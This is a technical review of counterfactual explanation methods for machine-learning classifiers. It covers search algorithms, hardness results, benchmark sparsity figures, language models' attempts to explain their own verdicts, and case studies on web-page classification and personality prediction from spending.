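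Gradient descent requires a model whose score changes smoothly. The score of a decision tree stays flat and then jumps, so its slope doesn't show which way to change the case. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, by Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), describes evolutionary methods as the common choice for trees and for categories such as occupation. These methods keep a collection of altered cases, combine and change them at random, and retain the best. Neither technique is guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual in general. Gradient descent can stop at a solution that no small change improves, even when a better one exists elsewhere.

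Searching in small steps is also a problem for likes and visits, because it produces fractions. Suppose someone has visited *p*, *q* and *r* and scores 1.3. If the program treats each visit as a number between 0 and 1 and measures distance by absolute differences, the nearest case outside the class lowers *p* from 1 to just under 0.57. A real visit can only be 0 or 1, and rounding *p* to the nearest whole number returns it to 1, which puts the person back in the class. The program would also adjust the values for all the pages the person never visited, unless the user told it not to.

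Another approach trains a second neural network to produce the altered cases. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) introduced one such network, FCx, which compresses a case into a few numbers and expands them into a similar case with the other verdict. Its training loss penalises distance, the number of changed features, unusual combinations, and impossible changes such as a lower age. Markou and colleagues tested it on four public data sets, including one for predicting income from census records. Such a network is trained to do well on average, so the explanation for a particular person may not be the smallest.

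### Solvers and nearest neighbours

Solver-based methods give an exact answer by turning the search into a mathematical problem for general-purpose software. In the four-page example, let *z* be 1 for a page that the explanation removes and 0 for a page that it keeps. The solver then has to

minimise *z*ₚ + *z*_q + *z*ᵣ + *z*ₛ, subject to 0.7*z*ₚ + 0.3*z*_q + 0.3*z*ᵣ + 0.3*z*ₛ > 0.6

In the solution, *z*ₚ is 1 and the rest are 0. Adding the condition *z*ₚ = 0 and running the solver again gives another explanation, {*q*, *r*, *s*}. Repeating this until no solution remains produces a complete list. Bertossi's declarative approach is similar. It describes the classifier and the definition of an explanation in logical rules and leaves the search to a solver.

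The model is a bigger obstacle for the solver than the number of columns. If explanations can only remove active features, the problem for an average Facebook user has 170 variables instead of 55,814. But the solver also needs a description of every neuron or every tree in the model, and it may have to work through an enormous number of combinations.

Nearest-neighbour methods start from a real person with the other verdict. NICE, short for "nearest instance counterfactual explanations", finds the closest such person in the training data and copies that person's values into the record one feature at a time. At each step it chooses the value that helps most, and it stops when the verdict changes. NICE always finds an answer, because copying every value would reproduce the neighbour.

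On sparse data, if distance is the number of differing columns, the nearest person outside the class may be someone with an almost empty record. Two users with 170 likes each and none in common differ in 340 columns, while a user with 170 likes and one with no likes differ in only 170. Copying values from an empty record means removing likes one by one, much as SEDC does.

| Method | What it needs | Guarantee | Suitability for thousands of sparse features |
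|---|---|---|---|
| Complete search | Verdicts | Minimum-size | Only for short records or very short explanations |
| SEDC | Scores | Minimum-size for linear models | Good, but slow for long explanations |
| LIME-C and SHAP-C | Scores | None on size | Good, but results vary between runs |
| Gradient descent | A smooth model | Nearest case only in special problems | Poor, because it produces fractions |
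| Solver | A full description of the model | Minimum-size or nearest, if it finishes | Good for linear models, doubtful for large non-linear ones |
| Nearest neighbour | Training data and scores | An answer, but not the smallest | Usable if the distance suits sparse data |

Ramon and colleagues compared only SEDC, LIME-C and SHAP-C. In their view, the other algorithms published by 2019 could not handle many thousands of yes-or-no features.

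### When no fast method can exist

Some of these weaknesses are unavoidable. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results on how hard it is to find a counterfactual within a set limit, such as a maximum number of changes. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for a large family of famous problems, for which nobody has found any. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

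| Model | Finding a closest counterfactual | Approximating one |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Easy | Unnecessary |
| Single decision tree | Easy | Unnecessary |
| Neural network with ReLU units | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Sum or average of many trees | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier, yes-or-no data | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Finding the fewest changes that would reverse a verdict is easy for a single decision tree. A program can go through the tree's end points that give the other verdict, count the changes needed to reach each one, and choose the smallest number. With many trees, the program has to consider how the changes affect all of them together. The problem is also easy for a single linear classifier but NP-hard for a group of them. Even for a single linear classifier, it becomes NP-hard if the altered case must pass a plausibility test performed by a neural network.

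The last column of the table contains the new results of Artelt and colleagues, who study the loss of Wachter and colleagues on yes-or-no data. They prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a result within a given factor of the best, even if that factor is 2 raised to any fixed power of the model's size. For neural networks, this holds even with one hidden layer. The proofs translate a standard hard problem, deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, into the search for a counterfactual. A good approximation would then solve the hard problem. An earlier result for ReLU networks had only ruled out factors up to roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons.

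This does not mean that SEDC's explanations might be exponentially too long, because the loss also counts how far the altered case is from the desired score, and in the worst case it is hard even to get close. By contrast, removing all the evidence always changes the classification if an empty record belongs to the default class, so the MovieLens user's explanation could never have exceeded 34 films. For a non-linear model, the difficulty is knowing whether a shorter explanation exists.

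An irreducible explanation is often much easier to find than a minimum-size one. If the model is monotonic, meaning that removing a feature never raises the score, a program can remove every feature and then put them back one at a time, taking a feature out again only if putting it back restores the original verdict. This requires one run of the classifier per feature, and the features still removed at the end are an irreducible explanation. The result depends on the order in which the features are put back. In the news-site model, putting the two versions of the site back first leaves the three other pages as the explanation, while putting those three back first leaves the two versions of the site. Listing every explanation can be hard even when finding one is easy, and Artelt and colleagues cite a proof of this for monotonic models.

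All these results concern the worst case, and most assume binary or categorical features. They don't show how often real models produce hard cases. Artelt and colleagues suggest studying average cases, and accepting a reasonable counterfactual when the application doesn't require the best one.

### Asking a language model for its own counterfactuals

When the classifier is a language model, a user can skip the search and ask the model what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They had seven models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease, using two to four features for each task. They collected each model's answers for every possible combination of feature values, 1,920 of them for income, so they could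 identify the smallest change that would alter each answer.

They then asked each model to edit the case so that the model would have given the other verdict, and showed it the edited case in a new conversation. An edit was valid if the verdict changed. To check whether it was also minimal, they calculated how much further the edit went than necessary, using a distance that runs from 0 to 1 across the whole data set.

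Without further instructions, the models gave edits that were nearly always valid but far too large. On average, only 2.89 percent matched a smallest possible change. When asked what would make a house expensive, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 proposed the largest house in the data set in 46 percent of cases. That house has four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Such an edit changes the classification but reveals almost nothing about the model's decision boundary.

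When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually made edits too small to change the classification. On the income task, average validity fell from 97.14 to 36.30 percent. The share of edits that matched a smallest possible change rose to 14.9 percent across all tasks, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any task.

| Task (o3) | Excess distance of valid edits, no instruction | Excess distance of valid edits, smallest requested | Exact matches, no instruction | Exact matches, smallest requested |
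|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 0.02 | 4.27% | 26.2% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0% | 17.5% |

The excess distances in the third column cover only the valid edits, which makes their small size less impressive. A small edit succeeds mainly when the case was already close to the boundary.

Mayne and colleagues examined three possible causes. The first was that the models' verdicts might be unstable, but when they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4 percent of its invalid edits failed under every wording. The second was that the models might be unable to compare distances, but the reasoning models picked the closest of four cases at least 98 percent of the time. The third, that the models do not predict their own verdicts when editing a case, fits better. In 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1,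 the model never tried to predict its own verdict on the edited case, and it often treated the classifier as a separate system it could not consult. Telling it to predict its own verdict raised validity only from 21.44 to 23.34 percent.

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and later work reports more favourable results on related abilities. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models of different sizes to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that changed the model's own verdict rose by 12 percentage points, and the edits stayed close to the original text. Changing the mood of a review may be easier than locating a threshold for house prices, since it often requires replacing only a few strongly worded phrases. Kalyvas and colleagues also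 compared the edits with the original text, not with the smallest edit that would have worked, so their results do not show that the edits were minimal.

When researchers told a model to name the important words before editing them, its edits looked better, because they were smaller and agreed more with the words that people had marked as important, but they changed the model's verdict less often.

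Newer models can explain their decisions in ordinary prose well enough to help predict what they will decide in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Other models predicted each tested model's verdicts on slightly different cases, with and without seeing its explanation of the original verdict. The explanations eliminated 11 to 37 percent of the wrong predictions. However, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that every predicting model got the new case wrong. The study did not ask the models to write counterfactuals, so it does not show whether they can now find the smallest edit that would change a verdict.

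The missing skill may be trainable. For *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of cases in which they edited a prompt and measured whether the model's behaviour changed. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two parameters. They trained models to predict whether such an edit would change the models' own behaviour, and the models improved on new cases and on a different kind of test. Karvonen and colleagues add that the prediction is of little use in itself, because one can run the edited prompt instead. The same applies to classification, because SEDC can treat a language model like any other classifier that gives a score, and it tests each explanation on the model before returning it.

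## Benchmark results: how short the explanations are

For a linear model, SEDC always finds a minimum-size explanation, but that minimum could be two features or two hundred. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) measured explanation sizes in *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, the final version of the study that introduced LIME-C and SHAP-C.

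### Thirteen data sets

Ten of the data sets record behaviour, such as films watched, pages liked and groceries bought, and three contain text. They have between 1,682 and 190,991 features. Ramon and colleagues trained a linear and a non-linear model on each data set, using logistic regression and a neural network for behaviour and two kinds of support vector machine for text. Each model put the highest-scoring test cases, between 1 and 30 percent of the total, in the class of interest. This choice affects the results because raising the decision threshold can shorten a given person's smallest explanation but cannot lengthen it.

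Ramon and colleagues then ran the three methods on 300 members of the class, or on all of them in the three data sets that had fewer. A method succeeded if it found an explanation of at most 30 features within five minutes. For comparison, they added a random method, which removes a feature at random, keeps the removal if the score falls, and continues until the verdict changes. Because it discards removals that don't lower the score, it does somewhat better than blind chance.

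| Data set | Model predicts | SEDC coverage, linear | SEDC coverage, non-linear | SEDC median size, linear | Random median size, linear | SEDC median size, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | Comments | 100% | 28.7% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ecommerce | Gender | 100% | 95.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Airline (text) | Sentiment | 100% | 100% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Twitter (text) | Topic | 100% | 100% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
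| Fraud | Fraud | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| YahooMovies | Gender | 100% | 98.7% | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| TaFeng | Age | 100% | 93.3% | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| KDD2015 | Dropout | 100% | 99.7% | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 20news (text) | Topic | 100% | 100% | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| MovieLens 100k | Gender | 100% | 100% | 2 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Facebook | Gender | 96.7% | 70.3% | 3 | 8 | 4.5 |
| MovieLens 1m | Gender | 98.7% | 89.7% | 3 | 9 | 3 |
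| LibimSeTi (dating) | Gender | 95.7% | 77.3% | 3 | 30 | 2.5 |

Coverage is the share of cases for which a method succeeded. SEDC averaged 99.31 percent on the linear models and 88.67 percent on the non-linear ones. In the 2019 version of the study, Ramon and colleagues reported 98.96 and 88.49 percent. LIME-C did slightly worse than SEDC on linear models, at 98.55 percent, and better on non-linear ones, at 92.69 percent.

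### Why SEDC fails on some non-linear models

SEDC may fail to find an explanation when no single removal changes the score. Suppose a neural network gives a score of 1 to anyone who likes at least three gaming pages, and 0 to everyone else. A user likes 85 pages, ten of them about gaming. Removing any one page leaves the score at 1, so SEDC picks pages arbitrarily until it has removed seven gaming pages. Thirty pages chosen at random from the 85 would include only three or four gaming pages on average, so the search will probably reach its limits first.

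LIME-C works better on such a model because it removes many pages at once. Some of its altered copies keep fewer than three gaming pages and score 0, which shows that the gaming pages matter.

On Flickr, all three methods explained the same 28.67 percent of users, or 86 of 300. The users had about three active features on average, and three features form only seven possible sets to remove, so a poor search order can hardly explain the low coverage. More likely, the network put most of these users in the class even when their records were empty, so removing features could not have changed the prediction. Without Flickr, average coverage on the non-linear models rises to 93.7 percent for SEDC and 98.0 percent for LIME-C.

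### The long upper tail

SEDC's median explanation had one to three features on every linear model. Explanation length varied considerably, especially where people have long records. On the linear Facebook model, the median was 3, but a quarter of the users needed eight or more features. No removal method could have given them shorter explanations, because SEDC is optimal for linear models. Another ten of the 300 users got no explanation, so either they needed more than 30 features or the search ran out of time.

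SEDC's longest explanations were longer on the non-linear Facebook model, where a quarter of its explanations had more than 13 features. The 2019 version reports a mean of 8.34 features for SEDC on this model, about twice its median. The mean for LIME-C on the same users was 3.55, so some of SEDC's long explanations were longer than necessary. Ramon and colleagues attribute this partly to the arbitrary choices and partly to their decision to stop at the first explanation found.

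These figures also leave out the hardest cases, because Ramon and colleagues compared sizes only for people whom every method had explained. On the non-linear Facebook model, they were at most 211 of the 300 users. If all the others needed more features than the measured median of 4.5, the median for all 300 would be about 13, near the upper quartile of those measured. The true figure is probably lower, since LIME-C found explanations of at most 30 features for many of the users SEDC missed.

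SEDC's median time was always under a second, and it was the lowest or tied for lowest in 25 of the 26 comparisons. However, SEDC took up to 212 seconds to find long explanations in the 2019 version, while LIME-C and SHAP-C never took more than nine seconds.

### Short compared with what?

In the MovieLens 1m data, an explanation that names three films uses only 0.08 percent of the 3,706 columns, but 1.8 percent of the roughly 168 films watched by each person whose classification is explained. The next table divides SEDC's median explanation sizes on the linear models by both the total number of columns and the number each person has active.

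| Data set | All features | Active features (mean) | Median size | Share of all features | Share of active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 190,991 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.0005% | 50% |
| Ecommerce | 21,880 | 2.6 | 1 | 0.005% | 38% |
| Airline | 5,183 | 7.8 | 1 | 0.02% | 13% |
| Twitter | 4,569 | 9.5 | 2 | 0.04% | 21% |
| Fraud | 107,345 | 11.8 | 1 | 0.0009% | 8.5% |
| YahooMovies | 11,915 | 25.2 | 2 | 0.02% | 7.9% |
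| TaFeng | 23,719 | 44.3 | 2 | 0.008% | 4.5% |
| KDD2015 | 4,835 | 49.0 | 3 | 0.06% | 6.1% |
| 20news | 41,356 | 68.0 | 2 | 0.005% | 2.9% |
| MovieLens 100k | 1,682 | 68.7 | 2 | 0.12% | 2.9% |
| Facebook | 122,924 | 83.0 | 3 | 0.002% | 3.6% |
| MovieLens 1m | 3,706 | 168.5 | 3 | 0.08% | 1.8% |
| LibimSeTi | 166,353 | 229.2 | 3 | 0.002% | 1.3% |

The ranking of datasets can reverse depending on whether explanation size is measured as a share of all features or of the user's active features. Flickr has the most concise explanations by the first measure and the least concise by the second, with a typical explanation containing half of the user's active features. Explanations for MovieLens 100k contain the largest share of all features, but one of the smaller shares of active features.

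The shares in the last column are approximate because each is a median divided by a mean. A few people with very long records raise the mean. Some LibimSeTi users, for example, had thousands of active features. The explanation therefore probably covers a larger part of a typical person's record than the table suggests.

The share of all features is the number of features in an explanation divided by the number of columns in the table, so it also depends on columns that are irrelevant to the explanation. If MovieLens added another 3,706 films that no one had watched, a logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights would give each of them a weight of zero. Every score and explanation would stay the same, but the share would halve, from 0.08 to 0.04 percent.

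This share does measure how much reading an explanation saves someone who would otherwise have to go through every weight in the model. That person reads a list of three films instead of 3,706. The share of active features is the better measure of how selective the explanation is about the person, and of how much of their behaviour would have had to be absent for the verdict to change. The plain count is enough for someone who only wants to know how much there is to read.

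Using a small share of all features is weak evidence that an explanation is concise, because even randomly chosen features can meet that standard. The random method needed nine films on MovieLens 1m, or 0.24 percent of the columns, and 30 features on LibimSeTi, or 0.02 percent. SEDC's contribution is to reduce both numbers to three. On Flickr, Ecommerce and Fraud, the random method did as well as the others because there were so few features to choose from.

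### Sparsity scores on ordinary tables

Most benchmarks of counterfactual methods use tables with at most a few dozen columns, such as age, income and occupation. Nearly everyone has a value in each column, so the two denominators are almost the same. These benchmarks call the size of an explanation its "sparsity", and they calculate it in different ways. The term here describes the explanation, not the data.

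Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 methods on 18 data sets and defined sparsity as the fraction of features that a method changes. The lowest possible score therefore depends on how many features the data set has. Changing one feature scores 0.5 on an artificial data set with two features, and 0.016 on 64-pixel pictures of digits. DiCE and CEGP changed the smallest fractions of features, but no method was best on every measure. CEGP, for example, was the slowest, at about 474 seconds on average.

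Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *RecourseBench*, counted changed columns instead. They tested 27 methods on four data sets, explaining the classifications of at most 50 people in each test. On linear models, the average number of changed columns ranged from 1 to all 7 for data on criminal reoffending, all 20 for credit data, and all 51 for census data on income. The census data has 51 columns because the software gives each category, such as each occupation, its own yes-or-no column, so a move from clerk to manager counts as two changes.

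The lowest averages in these tests are about as small as SEDC's medians on behavioural data. One column out of seven is 14 percent of the table, while three features out of 166,353 are 0.002 percent. The first share is nearly 8,000 times the second, although the counts are close. The methods and data differ too much for a strict comparison, but explanations on behavioural data look more concise mostly because the table is wider.

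When features are quantities, an explanation that changes few of them can also make a large total change. On the linear census model, a method called ClaPROAR altered all 51 columns slightly, for a total distance of 0.164. CoGS altered only 1.12 columns on average, but its total distance was 0.437, more than twice as large. With likes and visits, fewer removals always mean a smaller total change, because each removal changes a feature from 1 to 0.

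Failures can make a method look better as well. On the reoffending data with a neural network, CEMSP changed just 1.03 columns on average, but it found a valid counterfactual for only 58 percent of people, and the average covers only those. *FlowCF* (2026) likewise calculates sparsity over valid counterfactuals alone, with separate scores for categories and numbers. Other papers differ again:

- *PAR* (2026) counts only changes to features that a person could alter.
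- *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) ignores changes of 0.0001 or less.
- *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, uses the share of features left unchanged, so a higher score is better. It also gives the plain count, which it calls more human-friendly.

Suppose a loan applicant has ten features, four categorical and six numeric. A counterfactual changes the applicant's occupation, income and age.

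| Definition | Score |
|---|---|
| Furman and colleagues: fraction changed | 0.3 |
| *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*: fraction unchanged | 0.7 |
| *FlowCF*: fraction changed, by type | 0.25 for categories, 0.33 for numbers |
| *PAR*: alterable features changed | 2 |
| *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations*: features changed | 3 |
| Ahmed and colleagues: columns changed | 4 |

A reader comparing sparsity scores from two papers therefore needs to check how each paper defines sparsity, how many columns its dataset has, and what share of people its method failed to explain.

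### Whether short explanations are useful

None of these benchmarks tests whether a short explanation helps anyone. Ramon and colleagues chose the limit of 30 features partly because earlier researchers had doubted that very long explanations were useful, so the test favors short explanations by design. Researchers first used explanation size to check how well a method ranks features by importance. Two explanations with three features each get the same score, even if one makes sense to the reader and the other looks arbitrary.

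Ahmed and colleagues call their distance measures proxies for whether people could act on the advice. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, argues that there are no clear guidelines for choosing measures of counterfactuals, beyond checking that the verdict changes. He cites a review in which 97 percent of the papers stated that explanations serve users, though most had not tested the explanations with users.

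In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) showed 167 participants a selection from 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They asked whether each counterfactual was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the model's prediction seemed accurate. Across all 85, the number of changed features had almost no correlation with the combined rating (between −0.1 and 0.1).

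Liedeker and colleagues found a clear negative correlation between the number of changes and the ratings for mushrooms, but no significant correlation for heart disease. They interpret the mushroom result as a preference for fewer changes. However, their scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so if they used the ratings as recorded, a negative correlation would mean that people preferred more changes.

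With only 25 to 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, of about 0.5 or more. The data sets had 13 to 22 features, far fewer than behavioural data sets have. The participants rated the explanations but did not have to use them for a task.

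## Case studies: explanations for people in the same class

Benchmarks measure how long explanations are, but not which features they contain or how often the same features recur. Two case studies, one of web pages by Martens and Provost and one of spending and personality by Ramon and colleagues, include enough of their explanations to compare them. Although the first study is about web pages rather than people, a table of pages and words is sparse in the same way as a table of people and likes.

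### Adult web pages

Half of the 25,706 web pages in Martens and Provost's study had adult content. They trained a linear model on 90 percent of the pages, and it classified 96.2 percent of the rest correctly. With a limit of 30 words per explanation, SEDC found explanations for 84 percent of the classifications. The smallest explanation for a page had an average of 15.1 words, out of a vocabulary of 73,730. With a non-linear model, the average was 11.1 words.

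They printed explanations for four pages that the model had correctly classified as adult. Each page had between 36 and 89 different words, and its first explanation had between four and eight, or 4 to 17 percent of the words on the page. Three of the pages are in English, and the only word their first explanations share is "adult". The fourth page is in Spanish, and its explanation includes "mujeres" (women) and "gratis" (free). Spanish and English pages have few words in common, so their explanations could hardly have overlapped, however the search was done.

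The same page can also have many explanations. SEDC found 25 per page on average, although Martens and Provost stopped extending the search once it had found ten. For the page explained by "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult", the second explanation replaces "enter" with "erotica", and the third replaces it with "kinky". These three explanations share five of their six words, while explanations of different English pages share one. The overlap is this large partly because SEDC finds further explanations by adding different words to the same partial set. The page may have other, very different explanations that SEDC did not find.

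Across 100 pages, the explanations contained 810 different words, counting up to ten explanations per page. Martens and Provost take this as a sign that the explanations vary widely, but many words also recur. If 84 of the 100 pages had an explanation, and the smallest explanation for each averaged 15.1 words, those alone contained about 1,270 words, counting repeats. The most frequent words were "adult", "age", "enter", "site" and "sex".

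Martens and Provost needed more than 2,000 high-weight words to explain half of the pages, but a list of these 810 words would explain every page for which SEDC found an explanation, because it includes all the words in those explanations. The high-weight list has to be longer mainly because it includes so many rare words. Martens and Provost also ranked words by how often they appeared in explanations, and this ranking explained more pages overall than any other they tried. It had an advantage, though, because they appear to have built and tested it on the same 100 pages.

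### Websites that recur in many explanations

Moeyersoms and colleagues extended this way of ranking features. They used online advertising data for a luxury retailer, with several million columns, each for one web address. A linear model predicted which users would be interested in the retailer's products. They computed a counterfactual explanation for each user, added up each site's scores over all the explanations, and divided by the total. A site ranks high if it has a large weight and many people have visited it. They made a second ranking in the same way, using Shapley values for the verdict.

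The top site in the counterfactual ranking was ebay.com, with 7 percent of the total. It ranked only 17th by weight in the model, with 0.17 percent of the total weight. Over the top 1,000 sites, the counterfactual and Shapley rankings correlated at 0.97. Their correlations with the ranking by weight were between 0.60 and 0.75.

To test each ranking, Moeyersoms and colleagues kept only the sites at the top of the list, set all other sites to zero, and counted the users whom the model still put in the class. At almost every list length, the sites with the largest weights kept only about half as many users in the class as the sites on either of the two new lists. Unlike the test of Martens and Provost, this one checks whether the listed sites were enough to produce the classification.

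One site out of several million can have 7 percent of the total only if it appears in many people's explanations. Most pairs of people could still have explanations with no sites in common. If every explanation contained three sites, ebay.com would be in about 21 percent of the explanations, but only about 4 percent of pairs would share it.

### Personality and bank transactions

Ramon and colleagues studied 6,408 people, using a year of their bank transactions and their answers to a personality questionnaire. The questionnaire measured the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism (which covers anxiety, depression and emotional volatility). The transactions were summarized in 578 features. For each of 285 spending categories, two features give the share of the person's transactions and the share of their money that went to that category.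 The other eight describe the person's spending as a whole, such as the average transaction and the number of categories used.

The best models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Even these models were weak, with an average AUC of about 0.59. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the trait than to a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The seminar slides *Explainable AI for psychological profiling from behavioral data* (Ramon, Matz and colleagues, 2021) report AUCs from 0.534 to 0.618, with neuroticism the easiest trait to predict.

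SEDC, which changed features to their median values, produced explanations that used 0.3 percent of all features on average. They averaged 2.09 features for true positives, the people the model had correctly put in the class, and 1.79 for false positives. Two features are a larger share of a customer's own record. The median customer spent money in 43 categories and so had 86 non-zero category features and eight general ones, of which two features are about 2 percent.

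Most pairs of people in the class had explanations that shared no features, and 91.1 percent of the explanations for neuroticism were unique. The published version of the study, *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Behavioral Data* (Ramon, Farrokhnia and colleagues, 2021), gives eight examples. In the table below, categories marked "$" are shares of money, and the others are shares of transactions.

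| Person | Score | Would have had to be lower | Would have had to be higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | Computers & Electronics, Insurance, Shops | Clothing & Accessories, Restaurants |
| B | 0.66 | Pets, Shops, Veterinarians, Subscription ($) | |
| C | 0.65 | Shops, Internal Account Transfer ($), Subscription ($) | |
| D | 0.65 | Shops, Subscription ($) | |
| E | 0.65 | Food & Beverage, PayPal, Shops, Subscription ($) | |
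| F | 0.65 | Check, Department Stores, Shops | Supermarkets & Groceries |
| G | 0.64 | Shops, Tobacco, Subscription ($), Tobacco ($) | |
| H | 0.64 | Food & Beverage, Vintage & Thrift, Department Stores ($), Shops ($), Tobacco ($), Vintage & Thrift ($), variability of amounts | Clothing & Accessories, Arts & Entertainment ($) |

No two of these explanations are the same, but they have a lot in common. The explanations for the first seven people all include the share of transactions in "Shops", and H's includes the share of money spent there. Of the 28 pairs, 24 share at least one feature. All the features in D's explanation also appear in those of B, C, E and G. An explanation can therefore be unique because of a single extra feature, so the 91.1 percent figure does not show that the explanations have little in common.

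These eight people are not typical of the class. Their explanations have 4.4 features on average, about twice the overall mean, and longer explanations are more likely to share a feature. (The published table gives H's explanation a size of 8, but lists nine changes.)

F's explanation includes the share of transactions made in department stores, and H's includes the share of money spent there. Comparing the explanations feature by feature treats these as different, although both concern the same kind of shop.

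### One rule, different explanations

Ramon and colleagues also extracted global rules from the forests, with at most three conditions each. They put a customer in the "high neuroticism" class if either of these descriptions fits:

- At most 0.3 percent of the money goes through Square Cash, a payment app, the average transaction is at most $57.08, and at most 0.7 percent of transactions are for clothing and accessories.
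- More than 0.3 percent of the money goes through Square Cash, more than 0.5 percent goes on subscriptions, and at most 3.9 percent goes on loans and mortgages.

For the five traits, the rules matched the forest's classification for 72 to 82 percent of people (their fidelity), but identified only 45 to 60 percent of the people in the class (their recall). High fidelity is easy to achieve when the class is small. If a forest put a quarter of the customers in the class, a rule that put no one in it would have a fidelity of 75 percent and a recall of zero.

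Ramon and colleagues describe two women who fall under the same global rule but have different counterfactual explanations. The explanations of A and E in the table show how large such a difference can be. A would have had to buy electronics and insurance less often and clothes and restaurant meals more often. E would have had to spend less often on food and drink and through PayPal, and spend less money on subscriptions. The two explanations share only the feature "Shops".

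The rules only approximate the forest, so two people covered by the same rule may have reached the class through different trees. Their different explanations are evidence both that the rule is too coarse and that the two people differ.

The rules and the explanations also emphasize different features. Square Cash is in both rules for neuroticism but in none of the eight explanations. The rules use it to divide customers into two groups, and customers in either group can be in the class, so changing it alone doesn't necessarily move anyone out. "Shops" is in neither rule, although some form of it is in every explanation in the table.

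A short global list would also leave out tobacco, which ranks 73rd of the 578 features for the neuroticism model. But G's explanation includes both the number of tobacco purchases and the money spent on them. Ramon and colleagues argue in their slides that, for G, the local explanation gives information that a global list would not.

### Why higher scores mean longer explanations

In the spending study, the correlation between a person's score and the size of the explanation was 0.68 for neuroticism and between 0.44 and 0.87 for the other traits. This is mainly because people with higher scores are further above the threshold, so more features have to be removed before they leave the class. For example, if every page visit adds 0.3 to a score and the threshold is 1.0, someone who has visited four pages scores 1.2 and leaves the class after one removal, while someone who has visited five scores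 1.5 and needs two. The correlation is not perfect because real features differ in their effects.

In their web-page study, Martens and Provost printed explanations for six pages that the model, using a threshold of zero, had classified as adult but that were labeled non-adult. The explanations for three of them indicate that the pages did contain adult material, so their labels were probably wrong. The model misclassified the other three.

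| Type of page | Score | Words in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Probably mislabelled | 1.50 | 35 |
| Probably mislabelled | 0.81 | 24 |
| Probably mislabelled | 0.64 | 12 |
| Wrongly classified | 0.47 | 7 |
| Wrongly classified | 0.41 | 8 |
| Wrongly classified | 0.12 | 2 |

The score alone does not determine the size of an explanation. Among the four correctly classified pages, the one with a score of 0.89 had a four-word explanation, while the one with a score of 0.23 needed seven words. Martens and Provost think some pages are classified because of a few strong words and others because of many weak ones. Among the eight customers in the spending study, explanations do not get larger as the score rises either, but the scores are so close together that differences between features can easily outweigh the effect of the score. Four customers have a score of 0.65, and their explanations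 have two, three, four and four features.

Distance from the threshold can also explain why false positives have shorter explanations, since a model usually gives them lower scores than true positives. On the web pages, explanations averaged 9.2 words for false positives and 15.3 for true positives. The real gap is probably wider, because SEDC explained only 76.0 percent of the true positives within 30 words, compared with 90.3 percent of the false positives. The gap was much smaller in the spending study, at 1.79 features for false positives and 2.09 for true positives. This may be because the spending models distinguished so poorly between people with and without the trait that true and false positives had similar scores.

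A short explanation therefore often indicates that the classification was close to the threshold. It also leaves fewer features for two people to share, so some of the low overlap in the spending study may come from classifications that barely passed.

### Whether the explanations reflect unique behaviour

Ramon and colleagues conclude that the explanations vary because they reflect each person's unique behaviour, and there are good arguments for this. The forest, the search and the medians were the same for everyone in the class, and SEDC makes no random choices. Two customers with identical records would therefore have had identical explanations, so any difference between explanations must come from a difference in spending. Moving a feature that is already at the median has no effect, so the features that change the classification are ones on which the customer differs from the median.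 The low recall of the rules also suggests that a few common patterns do not describe the whole class.

Explanations also varied a great deal for the web pages, where the model was right 96.2 percent of the time, so the variety is not just caused by inaccurate models.

However, a very small difference in behaviour can produce a completely different explanation. Suppose two customers both spend unusually often in shops and unusually large amounts on subscriptions, and moving either feature to its median would change the verdict. For the first customer, changing "Shops" lowers the score by 0.051 and changing "Subscription" lowers it by 0.050. For the second, the numbers are swapped. If SEDC returns only the single feature that lowers the score most, their explanations don't overlap, although the two customers are almost the same. Uniqueness is also weak evidence because 578 features form 166,753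 possible pairs, so two-feature explanations would seldom be identical even if the search chose them at random.

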